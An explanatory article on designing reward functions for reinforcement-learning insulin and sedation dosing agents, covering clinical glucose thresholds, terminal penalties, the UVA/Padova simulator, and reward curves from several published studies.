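# Reward shaping with safety thresholds and terminal penalties in reinforcement learning for medical dosing

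## What does a dosing agent learn from, and what is a safety threshold?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In medical dosing, the action is an amount of drug, and the reward is a number that the designer computes from the patient's measurements, such as glucose for insulin, clotting time for heparin, or blood pressure for a sedative. The agent has no separate definition of good care, so training pushes it toward whatever dosing collects the most reward. Reward shaping means adding to or redesigning the reward to guide learning. In dosing, much of this work is setting two penalties, one for when a measurement crosses a clinical limit and one for when it goes so far that the run has to stop.

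Dosing is a popular use of reinforcement learning in medicine. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 intensive-care studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which concerned drug doses. Outside intensive care, the standard problem is dosing insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make it.

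### One decision every five minutes

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that gives a reading every five minutes. Adding an algorithm that turns the readings into doses creates an "artificial pancreas". Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained a neural network to do that job, and their set-up illustrates each of the standard terms.

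The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose a dose. Here it is the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. The *action* is the amount of insulin for the next five minutes, which can be zero but not negative. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action. Fox and colleagues used the negative of the Magni risk, a formula that turns a glucose value into a danger score. The score rises faster when glucose drops too low than when it climbs too high. Their reward is therefore never positive, and the agent does well by keeping it close to zero. The *policy* is the rule that takes a state and gives a dose.

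Training does not chase the next reward alone. It raises the *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole course of treatment, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much a delayed harm counts. Suppose a large dose at noon causes a dangerous low at three o'clock, 36 five-minute steps later. Fox and colleagues set γ at 0.99, and 0.99 to the 36th power is about 0.70, so the penalty for that low counts at 70% of its full value when the agent learns what the noon dose was worth. With γ at 0.9, it would count at about 2%, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the low. The effect also depends on the length of a step. In *GUIDE* (2026), a system that suggests actions to people with type 1 diabetes, rewards arrive once an hour, so three hours is only three steps,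 and a γ of 0.99 would reduce the penalty by only about 3%.

An *episode* is one course of treatment, simulated or recorded. In *GUIDE* it lasts 24 hours. Some episodes end because time runs out. Others end early because a measurement crossed a limit, and only these early endings count as *termination*. Fox and colleagues terminated an episode when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Their sensor can report only 40 to 400 mg/dL, so these limits can be applied only in a simulator, which tracks the true glucose.

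Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process, which assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption is false for real patients, and that causes a good part of the difficulty of dosing.

### Why a dose is hard to reward

Insulin works slowly. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a rule of thumb that a quarter of the original dose wears off every hour, so none remains after four hours. By that rule, one unit given an hour ago and two units given three hours ago leave 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 units still active. A glucose reading doesn't measure this remaining insulin. If an agent sees a high reading and doses again without accounting for the insulin still active, the doses add up ("insulin stacking") and cause low blood glucose hours later. The pump can stop giving insulin, but it can't remove what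 it has already given.

A reward based only on the current reading therefore favors the wrong action when the decision is made, and only later rewards in the return can correct for it. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tried to shorten this delay by computing the reward from a forecast of glucose over the next two hours, which already includes some of the damage from stacking. A designer can also wait for the outcome that matters most. Liu and colleagues describe a study of glucose targets in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in which the agent received +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. This is a sensible goal, but it is hard to learn from because one number at the end has to account for every decision along the way. Rewards based on clinical thresholds are a compromise.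 They give feedback at every step, but they are a proxy for the outcome rather than a measure of it.

The glucose readings are unreliable. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in the blood, and lags by about ten minutes when glucose is changing fast. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) splits the sensor's error into this delay, a calibration bias and random noise. A true glucose of 66 can therefore read as 74, and a reward that changes sharply at 70 will then change at the wrong time. Fox and colleagues' agent also isn't told when the patient eats. It has to infer meals from rising glucose, and by then the insulin is already late.

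Patients respond differently to the same dose. Kovatchev and colleagues gave three simulated people the same meal, with 75 grams of carbohydrate, and the same 5 units of insulin, and got three different glucose curves. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes virtual adults for whom one unit of insulin covers anywhere from about 7 grams of carbohydrate to nearly 30. For the same meal, the correct dose for the adult at the low end would be about four times what the adult at the high end needs. Fox and colleagues dealt with this variation by scaling the maximum dose to each patient's usual background insulin. This helps when the designer knows the patient, but Kwon and colleagues found that policies that respected safety limits on their training patients often broke them on new patients.

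### Thresholds and what lies beyond them

Most drugs have a *therapeutic window*, a range in which there is enough drug to work but not enough to cause harm. Clinicians often track this window by measuring something the drug changes rather than the drug itself. For heparin, which slows clotting, they measure clotting time, because the patient risks a clot if it stays too short and bleeding if it runs too long. They use blood pressure in a similar way during sedation, since too much of many sedatives lowers it until the organs get too little blood.

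For insulin, the measurement is glucose, and the limits are unusually well defined. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) gives four limits, with goals for how much of the day most adults should spend above or below them.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Name | What happens to the patient | Goal for most adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | Level 2 hypoglycaemia | The brain runs short of glucose; the patient needs treatment at once | Under 1% of the day |
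| Below 70 | Hypoglycaemia (level 1 from 54 to 69) | Shaking, sweating, hunger, a racing heart, confusion | Under 4%, including time below 54 |
| 70 to 180 | Target range | | Over 70% |
| Above 180 | Hyperglycaemia (level 1 up to 250) | Few immediate effects; over years, damage to eyes, nerves and kidneys | Under 25%, including time above 250 |
| Above 250 | Level 2 hyperglycaemia | The same damage, and a risk of ketoacidosis if insulin is lacking | Under 5% |

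*Time in range*, the share of time between 70 and 180, is the most common single score for a glucose controller. Readings of 68 and 40 lower it by the same amount, which is one reason clinicians report time below 54 separately. A sensor that reads every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so a goal of "under 1%" allows only two.

The main difference between low and high glucose is how quickly they cause harm. Low glucose can lead to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death within a single episode. The patient may also get no warning. A healthy body responds to falling glucose with adrenaline at roughly 70 mg/dL, but many people with long-standing diabetes have lost that response. The association therefore treats any reading below 70 as clinically important, whether or not the patient feels it. High glucose mostly causes harm slowly. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial,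 a large randomised trial in type 1 diabetes, patients on intensive treatment developed eye, nerve and kidney complications at rates 50 to 76% lower than patients on standard treatment, and the benefit built up over years.

Ketoacidosis is the fast-developing danger of high glucose. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and produces acids called ketones, which make the blood acidic. The glucose threshold for ketoacidosis is less definite than it looks in the table. *Incidence and risk factors of hyperglycemic emergencies in adults with diabetes* sets it at 250 mg/dL, provided there are ketones in the urine, while *Effects of statins on glycemic control and cardiovascular events* sets it at 200 and also requires blood tests. Risk changes continuously with glucose, and committees chose cutoffs such as 250 and 70 so that clinicians could act on them.

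A *safety threshold* in a reward function is a clinical value at which the reward changes its level or slope. *GUIDE* uses such thresholds. Its reward is highest in the middle of the target range, falls linearly toward either edge, and becomes a penalty outside the range. Fox and colleagues' reward varies smoothly, with abrupt changes only at 10 and 1,000 mg/dL, where the episode ends. A reward can therefore account for clinical risk without changing abruptly at clinical thresholds, but this makes it harder for a clinician to see what the agent is being penalized for.

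### The simulator behind most of the evidence

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and some mistakes with insulin would kill a patient, which is reason enough to do most of this work in simulation. Simulation is also fast. According to *Diabetes Technology*, a simulated day of automatic insulin control takes under two seconds, and Fox and colleagues used over 2.1 million simulated hours, about 240 years of one patient's life. To study rewards, a researcher can also run the same patient through the same meals twice, changing only the penalty for low blood sugar, and see its effect.

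Nearly everyone uses a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, a set of equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. Glucose from a meal passes through the stomach and gut into the blood, the liver adds more, the brain takes a constant amount, and the other tissues take more when insulin rises. Insulin from the pump seeps into the blood from under the skin with a delay. A virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in these equations (26 of them in Kovatchev and colleagues' account), drawn at random from distributions meant to match real people. Further models add the errors of particular sensors and the behaviour of particular pumps.

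In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control algorithms. In April the FDA allowed a human trial based on simulation alone, which according to UVA Health cut development from several years to six months. The full version has 300 virtual patients. Most reinforcement learning papers use a free, smaller Python version from Xie (2018), *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*. It has 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children).

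Xie's program follows the 2008 version of the model. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* recounts that this version underestimated hypoglycaemia, so Dalla Man and colleagues revised it in 2013. They had found that insulin's effect grows stronger once glucose drops below a certain point. The 2008 equations left out this change, as well as glucagon, the hormone that brings glucose back up. Researchers therefore often test their penalties for low glucose on a model that is least accurate when glucose is low. The 2008 and 2013 versions also give the same response to the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, a flaw that *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* says a 2017 version corrected.

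The simulator is still useful for screening, as Kovatchev and colleagues recommended, because a policy that harms virtual patients is a poor candidate for real ones. They also said plainly that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. *DiabAgent* (2026), which has its own newer simulator, gives the same caution about its results.

### What the designer has to decide

The clinical thresholds mark where the target range ends, but the designer still has to choose how the reward varies inside and outside it. If every reading from 70 to 180 earns the same reward, the reward doesn't favor 110 over 72, even though at 72 a small sensor error or a late meal dose is enough to cause a low.

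The second decision is how *unequal the penalties* should be. A patient whose glucose is 30 mg/dL below the range is at 40 and needs sugar immediately. At 30 mg/dL above the range, the patient is at 210, which is undesirable but not much worse than that for an hour or two. The association's goals allow about six times as much time above the range as below it. This suggests that avoiding lows is the higher priority, but the factor of six should not be read as a ratio of penalties.

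Finally, a *terminal penalty* discourages the agent from ending an episode early. When every reward is negative, as in Fox and colleagues' design, a shorter episode accumulates fewer negative rewards, and the quickest way to end one is to drive glucose to a lethal extreme. They added a penalty of 100,000 for that outcome so that it would never yield a higher total reward than continuing.

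## How is a target range turned into a reward curve?

A target range classifies glucose readings as good or bad, but a reward function must assign each one a number, which can be plotted against glucose as a curve. The agent learns by comparing the results of different doses, so it learns most easily where the curve slopes and a small improvement in glucose earns a slightly higher reward. On a *flat stretch*, the reward stays the same whether the patient gets better or worse. At a *cliff*, a 1 mg/dL difference in glucose changes the reward by a large amount. A curve *saturates* when it levels off at its highest or lowest value.

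A flat stretch in the reward curve makes learning harder but not impossible, since later rewards also count. Suppose glucose is at 300 and one dose brings it back into range an hour sooner than another. The better dose earns an extra hour of in-range rewards, but the agent has to connect those rewards to a decision it made hours earlier, with a meal or several other doses in between.

### Steps and cliffs

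The simplest curve pays 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. With glucose written as g:

$$r(g) = \begin{cases} 1 & 70 \le g \le 180 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This binary reward is equivalent to time in range. If a policy keeps a patient in range for a share p of the time, each step earns p on average, and the return is p/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a time in range of 70% gives a return of 70, and 75% gives 75. The agent therefore trains directly on the score that clinicians use most, but it gets the same reward for a glucose level of 181 mg/dL as for 400, and for 69 as for 30.

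Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, tried this reward on agents they trained with records from 100 users of a commercial artificial pancreas. The reward gave too little information about high glucose, and the agents sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals, as one would expect from a reward with a long flat stretch above 180. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) includes a reward with an even longer flat stretch, which gives 1 for any reading above 70. It represents a patient whose priority is avoiding lows. An agent trained on it alone could score very well by never giving insulin.

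The reward is also flat across the target range. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) describe a simulated patient who earns the maximum reward of +10 with glucose at 80 mg/dL, one hour after an insulin dose. By the four-hour rule of thumb, three quarters of that insulin is still active, and the patient is 10 mg/dL above the threshold for a low. An agent can learn to keep a margin above 70 mg/dL, but only from the times when glucose falls below 70. Taku and colleagues trained their agent for 10 episodes on data from 12 people, so their results can't show whether it learned to keep a margin.

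Adding steps to the reward gives the agent more detailed feedback. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* uses twelve steps, based on the highest and lowest glucose after a meal. The agent gets +50 if glucose stays in range and −30 if it dips just below 70 mg/dL, with another 10 subtracted for every further 5 mg/dL, down to −80 below 45. A low of 52 is therefore penalized more than a low of 62, but lows of 44 and 25 get the same penalty. Kwon and colleagues add a step inside the range, with a bonus of 0.2 between 90 and 140 and 0.1 in the rest of the range. The agent gets the smaller bonus only if it takes no action, which encourages it not to intervene when a patient's glucose is 160.

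A stepped reward changes abruptly at each boundary, and some boundaries are in odd places. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a reward of +1 from 90 to 140 and +0.1 in the rest of the target range. In the final version, the reward just below 70 is −0.6 and falls gradually from there. A drop from 91 to 89 therefore lowers the reward by 0.9, while a drop from 71 to 69 lowers it by only about 0.7, even though the first change is harmless and stays within the target range.

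Sensor error makes it harder to learn from a reward that jumps at a threshold. Suppose a patient's true glucose is steady at 72 mg/dL and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. About 42% of the readings will be below 70, so a binary reward based on those readings will be 1 or 0 almost at random. Averaged over many readings, the reward still rises gradually with true glucose near the threshold, so the agent can learn that 72 is worse than 80. But it needs far more data than it would if the reward for each reading also changed gradually.

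Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, started from a published reward that stays between −1 and 0 for readings above 40 mg/dL and drops to −15 at 40. They thought it penalized mild lows too little, and they expected sudden jumps in the reward to make the policy oscillate during training. So they replaced the part between 40 and 70 with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that lowers the reward gradually. They kept the heavy penalty below 40, where a sudden drop is easier to justify because the patient's life is in danger.

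### Curves that slope toward a target

The most direct way to get rid of flat stretches is to penalize the distance from a single target value. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* tests several such formulas with a target of 108 mg/dL, including the plain distance and its square:

$$r(g) = -|g - 108| \qquad\qquad r(g) = -(g - 108)^2$$

Both formulas now correctly rank any two readings on the same side of the target, but they can misrank readings on opposite sides. A glucose of 40 is 68 below the target and a glucose of 176 is 68 above it, so both formulas give them the same score, though 40 is an emergency and 176 is within the target range. A reading of 180, only slightly higher, scores worse than 40.

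Squaring the distance from the target makes the curve nearly flat around the target and steep far away. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* uses the fourth power instead, −(g − 125)⁴, which is meant to hold glucose in a tight band. One reading of 300 then receives about the same penalty as 100 readings of 180, so the penalty for a single spike after a meal can exceed the total for the rest of the day.

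Neural networks train poorly when rewards vary widely, so many designers keep rewards small. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* started with penalties as large as −10, then brought all rewards into the range from −1 to 1 to make training more stable. One way to shrink rewards is to divide them all by the same number, as *GUIDE* does with 1,000, which keeps the shape of the curve. The other is to cap them, which flattens part of the curve, usually at the extremes, where the patient is in most danger.

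A Gaussian, or bell curve, is capped by its formula:

$$r(g) = e^{-(g-108)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The reward follows a bell curve that peaks at 1 at the target and approaches 0 on both sides, and σ sets its width. When σ is 40, the reward is 0.005 at a reading of 200 and essentially 0 at 300. The curve slopes so little between them that a learning agent will treat it as flat.

A triangular reward curve rises in a straight line to a peak at the target and falls in a straight line on the other side. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* uses one that rises from 0 at a glucose of 72 to 1 at 108, then falls back to 0 at 180. Above 180 the reward stays at 0, so a glucose of 400 scores the same as 180. Below 72 the reward drops to −100 at 54 and stays there, so the agent gets the same penalty at 53 as at 30.

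*GUIDE* also has a triangle inside the range, but its penalties keep growing outside it. Curves made of straight pieces like this are called piecewise linear:

$$r(g) = \begin{cases} -7\,(70 - g) & g < 70 \\ 100\left(1 - \dfrac{|g-125|}{55}\right) & 70 \le g \le 180 \\ -2\,(g - 180) & g > 180 \end{cases}$$

The pieces meet at 0 at both edges of the range, so the curve is continuous, and it has no flat stretches. The table shows the rewards for the same readings under four of these shapes. The columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

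| Glucose (mg/dL) | Binary | Distance from 108 | Gaussian (σ = 40) | *GUIDE*'s piecewise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | −68 | 0.06 | −210 |
| 65 | 0 | −43 | 0.31 | −35 |
| 72 | 1 | −36 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 110 | 1 | −2 | 1.00 | 73 |
| 176 | 1 | −68 | 0.06 | 7 |
| 200 | 0 | −92 | 0.01 | −40 |
| 300 | 0 | −192 | 0.00 | −240 |

Designers disagree about whether the reward should peak within the target range or stay flat across it. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* uses a smooth risk score because it pulls glucose toward an ideal value of about 112.5 mg/dL, which range segments would not do. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a zone rather than a single target because glucose naturally fluctuates. Under *GUIDE*'s curve, bringing a patient from 150 mg/dL down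 to 125 raises the score from 55 to 100, so the agent is rewarded for giving insulin the patient doesn't need. A flat zone removes that incentive, but it also gives the agent no reason to prefer 110 to 72. A zone narrower than the clinical range is a reasonable compromise if it is well placed.

### An insulin reward for patients after heart surgery

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used a narrower zone. Surgery raises glucose even in people without diabetes, and their model, GLUCOSE, recommends an insulin dose each hour for the first day afterwards. Its reward for a glucose of g is:

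$$r(g) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & 140 \le g < 180 \\ 0.2 - \dfrac{1.2}{70}\,(140 - g) & 70 \le g < 140 \\ 0.2 - 0.03\,(g - 180) & 180 \le g < 220 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Glucose readings from 140 to 180, the target that guidelines recommend for critically ill patients, get the highest reward, +0.2. The reward falls to −1 on both sides of this range without sudden drops. It goes no lower than −1, so readings of 65 and 30 get the same score, although 65 is a mild low and 30 can be fatal.

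Surprisingly, the reward also falls more steeply on the high side than on the low side. It drops by 1.2 over 40 mg/dL on the high side (0.03 per mg/dL) and by the same amount over 70 mg/dL on the low side (about 0.017 per mg/dL). A reading of 100, which is normal in a healthy person, scores −0.49, the same as a reading of 203. Because the reward has almost reached its low-side floor by 75, a fall from 75 to 30 lowers it by only 0.09, about as much as a rise from 180 to 183.

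The agent still learns to avoid lows and keep them short. Its reward starts to drop when glucose falls below 140, which encourages it to reduce insulin long before the patient is in danger. Getting back above 70 also takes longer from 30 than from 65, so a deeper low means more hours at −1. But the reward doesn't directly penalize a deep low more than a shallow one.

GLUCOSE uses distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average. Desman and colleagues chose it partly to capture rare events such as hypoglycaemia. It can estimate how likely a low is but not how deep, because the reward is the same for blood glucose readings of 65 and 30 mg/dL.

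They also subtract a penalty for the dose a, in units of insulin:

$$0.001\,a^2$$

The penalty grows with the square of the dose, reaching 0.1 at the model's cap of 10 units an hour. This encourages the agent to spread insulin out, since two 5-unit doses have a combined penalty of 0.05, half that of one 10-unit dose. Kwon and colleagues instead use a penalty of 0.005 per unit plus a fixed 0.005 per injection, which slightly favors one large dose over two small ones. In GLUCOSE, the penalty is small next to the glucose reward. When glucose is above target, the maximum penalty equals the change in reward from a glucose difference of about 3 mg/dL.

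Desman and colleagues trained the model on the hospital records of 5,228 patients, then tested it on 920 more from the same hospital and 649 from a database covering 208 US hospitals. They set the discount factor γ to 0.67, so a reward three hours later counts for 30% as much as an immediate one. A patient whose glucose stayed between 140 and 180 mg/dL without insulin would have a return of about 0.6, and one whose glucose stayed below 70 would have a return of about −3.

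| | GLUCOSE (estimated return) | Treating clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.0 | −1.29 |
| Other hospitals | −0.63 | −1.02 |

The second row is the better guide because the team trained 200 models and picked the one that scored best on the test patients in the first row. In both rows, the clinicians' scores also depend on a goal they may not have had. A clinician who kept a patient at 110 mg/dL all day would have met the study's definition of good control, 70 to 180 mg/dL, but lost 0.31 in reward every hour. Patients in the other hospitals had an average glucose of 134.5 mg/dL, slightly below the range with the highest reward.

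GLUCOSE's recommended doses follow the shape of its reward. It recommended less insulin on average than clinicians gave when blood glucose was below 180, and more when it was above 200. The largest disagreements were near 140, the lower edge of the zone, where clinicians in the first hospital gave an average of 5.9 units and the model recommended 1.8.

Specialists mostly agreed with the model. Two endocrinologists chose hourly doses for 20 of the patients, knowing how each case turned out. In the first hospital, GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by 0.9 units on average, and the treating clinicians' doses by 1.97. In the other hospitals, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Two intensive-care doctors, who didn't know which doses came from the model, rated it at least as safe as the eight clinicians they compared it with. These comparisons are better evidence than the returns because they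 don't depend on the reward. Still, no patient has received a dose on the model's advice, and 20 cases are too few to show how it handles rare severe lows.

### A sedation reward built from two smooth steps

A logistic function is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1. Adding one at the bottom of a target range and subtracting another at the top produces a plateau with rounded edges. This double-logistic shape works for any measurement that should stay within a range, such as clotting time during heparin treatment.

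Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it for intensive-care patients on propofol, a sedative that lowers blood pressure, and fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. They wanted to keep mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, between 65 and 85 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). For a pressure of m, the reward is:

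$$r(m) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(m-65)}} - \frac{2}{1+e^{-(m-85)}} - 1$$

At 75, the first term is almost 2 and the second is almost 0, so the reward is about 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. At 40, both terms are almost 0, so the reward is about −1.

| Pressure (mmHg) | 40 | 60 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |

Nearly all of the change in reward happens within 5 mmHg of each edge of the target range. The reward is practically the same at 60 mmHg and at 40, although 60 is slightly low and 40 can deprive the brain and other organs of blood. The curve is continuous, but because the measurement varies by several mmHg, it behaves much like a binary reward.

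Later rewards partly make up for this in GLUCOSE, but they can't here, because Eghbali and colleagues set γ at 0.001, the value that worked best on their validation data. With hourly steps, a reward one hour later counts for a thousandth of its value, so the agent learns almost entirely from the next reading. If that reading will be below 60 whatever dose the agent picks, the pressure reward gives the agent almost no reason to choose one dose over another.

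The same formula fails for the second target, the sedation score, which runs from 1 (unarousable) to 7 (dangerous agitation). The team wanted to keep the score at 3 or 4, so they replaced 65 and 85 with 3 and 4 and changed nothing else. Each step needs several points to rise, but 3 and 4 are only one point apart, so the second step cancels most of the first. Eghbali and colleagues describe a reward close to 1 inside the range, but the printed formula peaks at −0.51, halfway between 3 and 4, and falls to −0.94 at a score of 7. The sedation reward therefore varies by about 0.4 and the pressure reward by 2, so sedation, the drug's main purpose, has about a fifth as much influence as pressure. Multiplying the exponents by 10 would fix this, raising the peak to 0.97.

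Another rule gives the agent the combined reward, minus 0.02 times the dose, only if the patient has moved closer to the target ranges since the previous hour. Otherwise the agent gets 0, which Eghbali and colleagues intend as a penalty. But the combined reward is negative when the patient's pressure is outside its target range, so if the training code matches the printed equations, the agent does better when a patient in danger fails to improve. For example, if a well-sedated patient's pressure rises from 40 to 50, the agent gets about −1.5, but if the pressure stays at 40 or falls further, the agent gets 0.

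The reported results are still good. The data came from 1,757 patients, and the team tested the policy on 351 of them. Pressure was outside its range 18% of the time under the policy and 45% under the clinicians. The sedation score was outside its range 9% of the time under the policy and 17% under the clinicians. The policy also used less than half as much propofol as the clinicians did. However, a neural network predicted how patients would respond to the policy's doses, so these figures compare predicted responses with real ones. Time out of range also counts pressures of 60 and 40 equally, so it can't reveal the weakness in the reward.

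### Scoring the next hours instead of the current reading

Each of these curves scores a single reading, but insulin acts over hours. One alternative is to wait and score all the readings that follow a dose. In *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses one dose per meal, so the reward can average the scores of all the readings until the next meal, for up to five hours. Each reading earns 0.5 in range, −0.8 or lower above it, and −1.5 or lower below it. In an example with three doses for the same meal, one dose gave 58.3% time in range and another gave 53.3%. The first scored slightly lower, −0.112 against −0.107, because more of its out-of-range readings were lows.

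A system that acts every hour can't wait five hours for each reward. *GUIDE* instead scores the next hour of predicted glucose. Every hour it can recommend a dose of insulin, a snack or nothing, and a prediction model trained on the patient's own data forecasts the next twelve five-minute readings. The glucose part of the reward is the sum of their piecewise scores:

$$r_{\text{glucose}}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{12} r(g_{t+k})$$

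Two patients both have a glucose reading of 150 mg/dL. One stays there, and the other falls by 8 mg/dL every five minutes, reaching 54 after an hour. A reward based on the current reading would give both 55. Over the next hour, the steady patient scores 655 and the falling one 388, so the agent is penalized for the fall before the low happens.

But 388 is still more than the 327 given to a patient who stays at 165 for the hour, even though the first patient ends at 54. The falling patient passes through the best part of the range on the way down, and because the reward is a sum, those readings offset the low at the end. The next hour's reward will be much worse, and with γ at 0.98 the agent takes nearly all of that into account. A designer who wanted the forecast-based reward to discourage lows without relying on the next hour's reward could score the lowest predicted reading separately.

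*GUIDE*'s one-hour forecast also ends before rapid-acting insulin reaches its peak effect, which Taku and colleagues put at 90 to 120 minutes. *GUIDE* can schedule a dose for any five-minute slot in that hour, and a dose in the last slot has almost no time to affect the readings that count toward its reward. The forecast shortens the delay between a dose and its reward, but later rewards still have to account for much of the dose's effect.

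*GUIDE* adds terms for behavior, such as penalties for eating again too soon or repeating actions. Their coefficients go up to 2,000, while an hour of perfect glucose gives a reward of 1,200. *GUIDE* limits the size of each term and aims to keep glucose the dominant part of the reward, but the coefficients alone don't show whether it succeeds.

In simulations based on 25 adults, the best of five learning algorithms reached 85.5% time in range, with 0.5% of the time below 70. The patients' own records showed 77.4% and 1.4%, but those figures came from real conditions, where people don't follow every recommendation. The simulated task was also fairly easy, since a policy that chose its actions at random reached 62% time in range. The same prediction model supplied the forecasts and simulated the patients, so every forecast was correct. With a real patient, some forecasts would be wrong, and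 the agent would be rewarded for glucose levels that never occurred. All five algorithms used the same reward, so comparing them can't show how much the forecast helped.

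## Why are dangerous lows and highs penalised unequally, and by how much?

Low glucose can kill a patient within hours, while high glucose mostly does its damage over years. Most papers on insulin dosing, including the one by Fox and colleagues, give a sentence or two to this effect to justify penalising lows more heavily. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning*, specify that lows are worse than *temporary* highs. An hour at 250 mg/dL after lunch does little harm, but the same hour every day for ten years can damage the eyes and kidneys. A reward that scores one reading at a time penalises each of those hours equally, whether it is isolated or part of a daily pattern. The penalty for a high reading therefore has to reflect its small contribution to long-term damage, while the penalty for a low reading has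 to reflect a small chance of severe, immediate harm.

*A closed-loop artificial pancreas based on risk management (2011)* gives a second reason for caution, that insulin can't be removed once delivered. This isn't strictly a reason for unequal penalties, because if the agent looks far enough ahead, a later low already reduces its return and it learns to dose cautiously. The argument is stronger when γ is small or the reward covers only the next hour.

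These arguments establish which side should cost more, but they don't give a number. Most designers take the number from one of two formulas.

### The Kovatchev risk

Penalising glucose by its distance from a target understates the danger of lows because the glucose scale is asymmetric. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* points out that, with a target of 100 mg/dL, a high of 300 is 200 away while a low of 50 is only 50 away.

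In 1997 Boris Kovatchev and colleagues dealt with this by stretching the low end of the scale and compressing the high end, using a logarithm. The Kovatchev risk of a glucose reading g is:

$$f(g) = 1.509\left[(\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\right] \qquad\qquad r(g) = 10\,f(g)^2$$

For a reading of 70, ln g is 4.248, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.797. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.584, and multiplying by 1.509 gives f, which is −0.881. Squaring f and multiplying by 10 gives a risk of 7.8. For a reading of 180, f is +0.879 and the risk is 7.7. The risk is zero at a reading of about 112. f is negative below that reading and positive above it, but squaring f makes the risk positive in both directions.

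The two ends of the target range therefore count as equally dangerous. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues (2020) point out that, beyond this range, going from 70 to 50 mg/dL adds about as much risk as going from 180 to 250 mg/dL. Both increases are 14.7. Risk rises faster per mg/dL on the low side, but the formula treats a low and a high of the same clinical grade almost alike.

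The constants are chosen so that the risk reaches 100 at both 20 and 600 mg/dL, the ends of the scale, and is equal at both ends of the target range. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* recalculated them in the same way for a sensor that reads from 40 to 500 mg/dL and a target of 70 to 140. Under the new constants, 140 is as risky as 70, whereas its risk under the original ones is only 1.7. This difference comes from the researchers' choice of target range, not from any change in the harm of a reading of 140.

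### The Magni risk, and what it tolerates

Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, kept the form of the equation and changed the constants. They were comparing insulin controllers in simulation and wanted an index "to better suit control performance results". They required readings of 70 and 280 to score 25 each, and readings of 50 and 400 to score the same as each other. These conditions are enough to determine the three constants:

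$$r(g) = 10\left[3.5506\left((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 84.3 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 90 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 140 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

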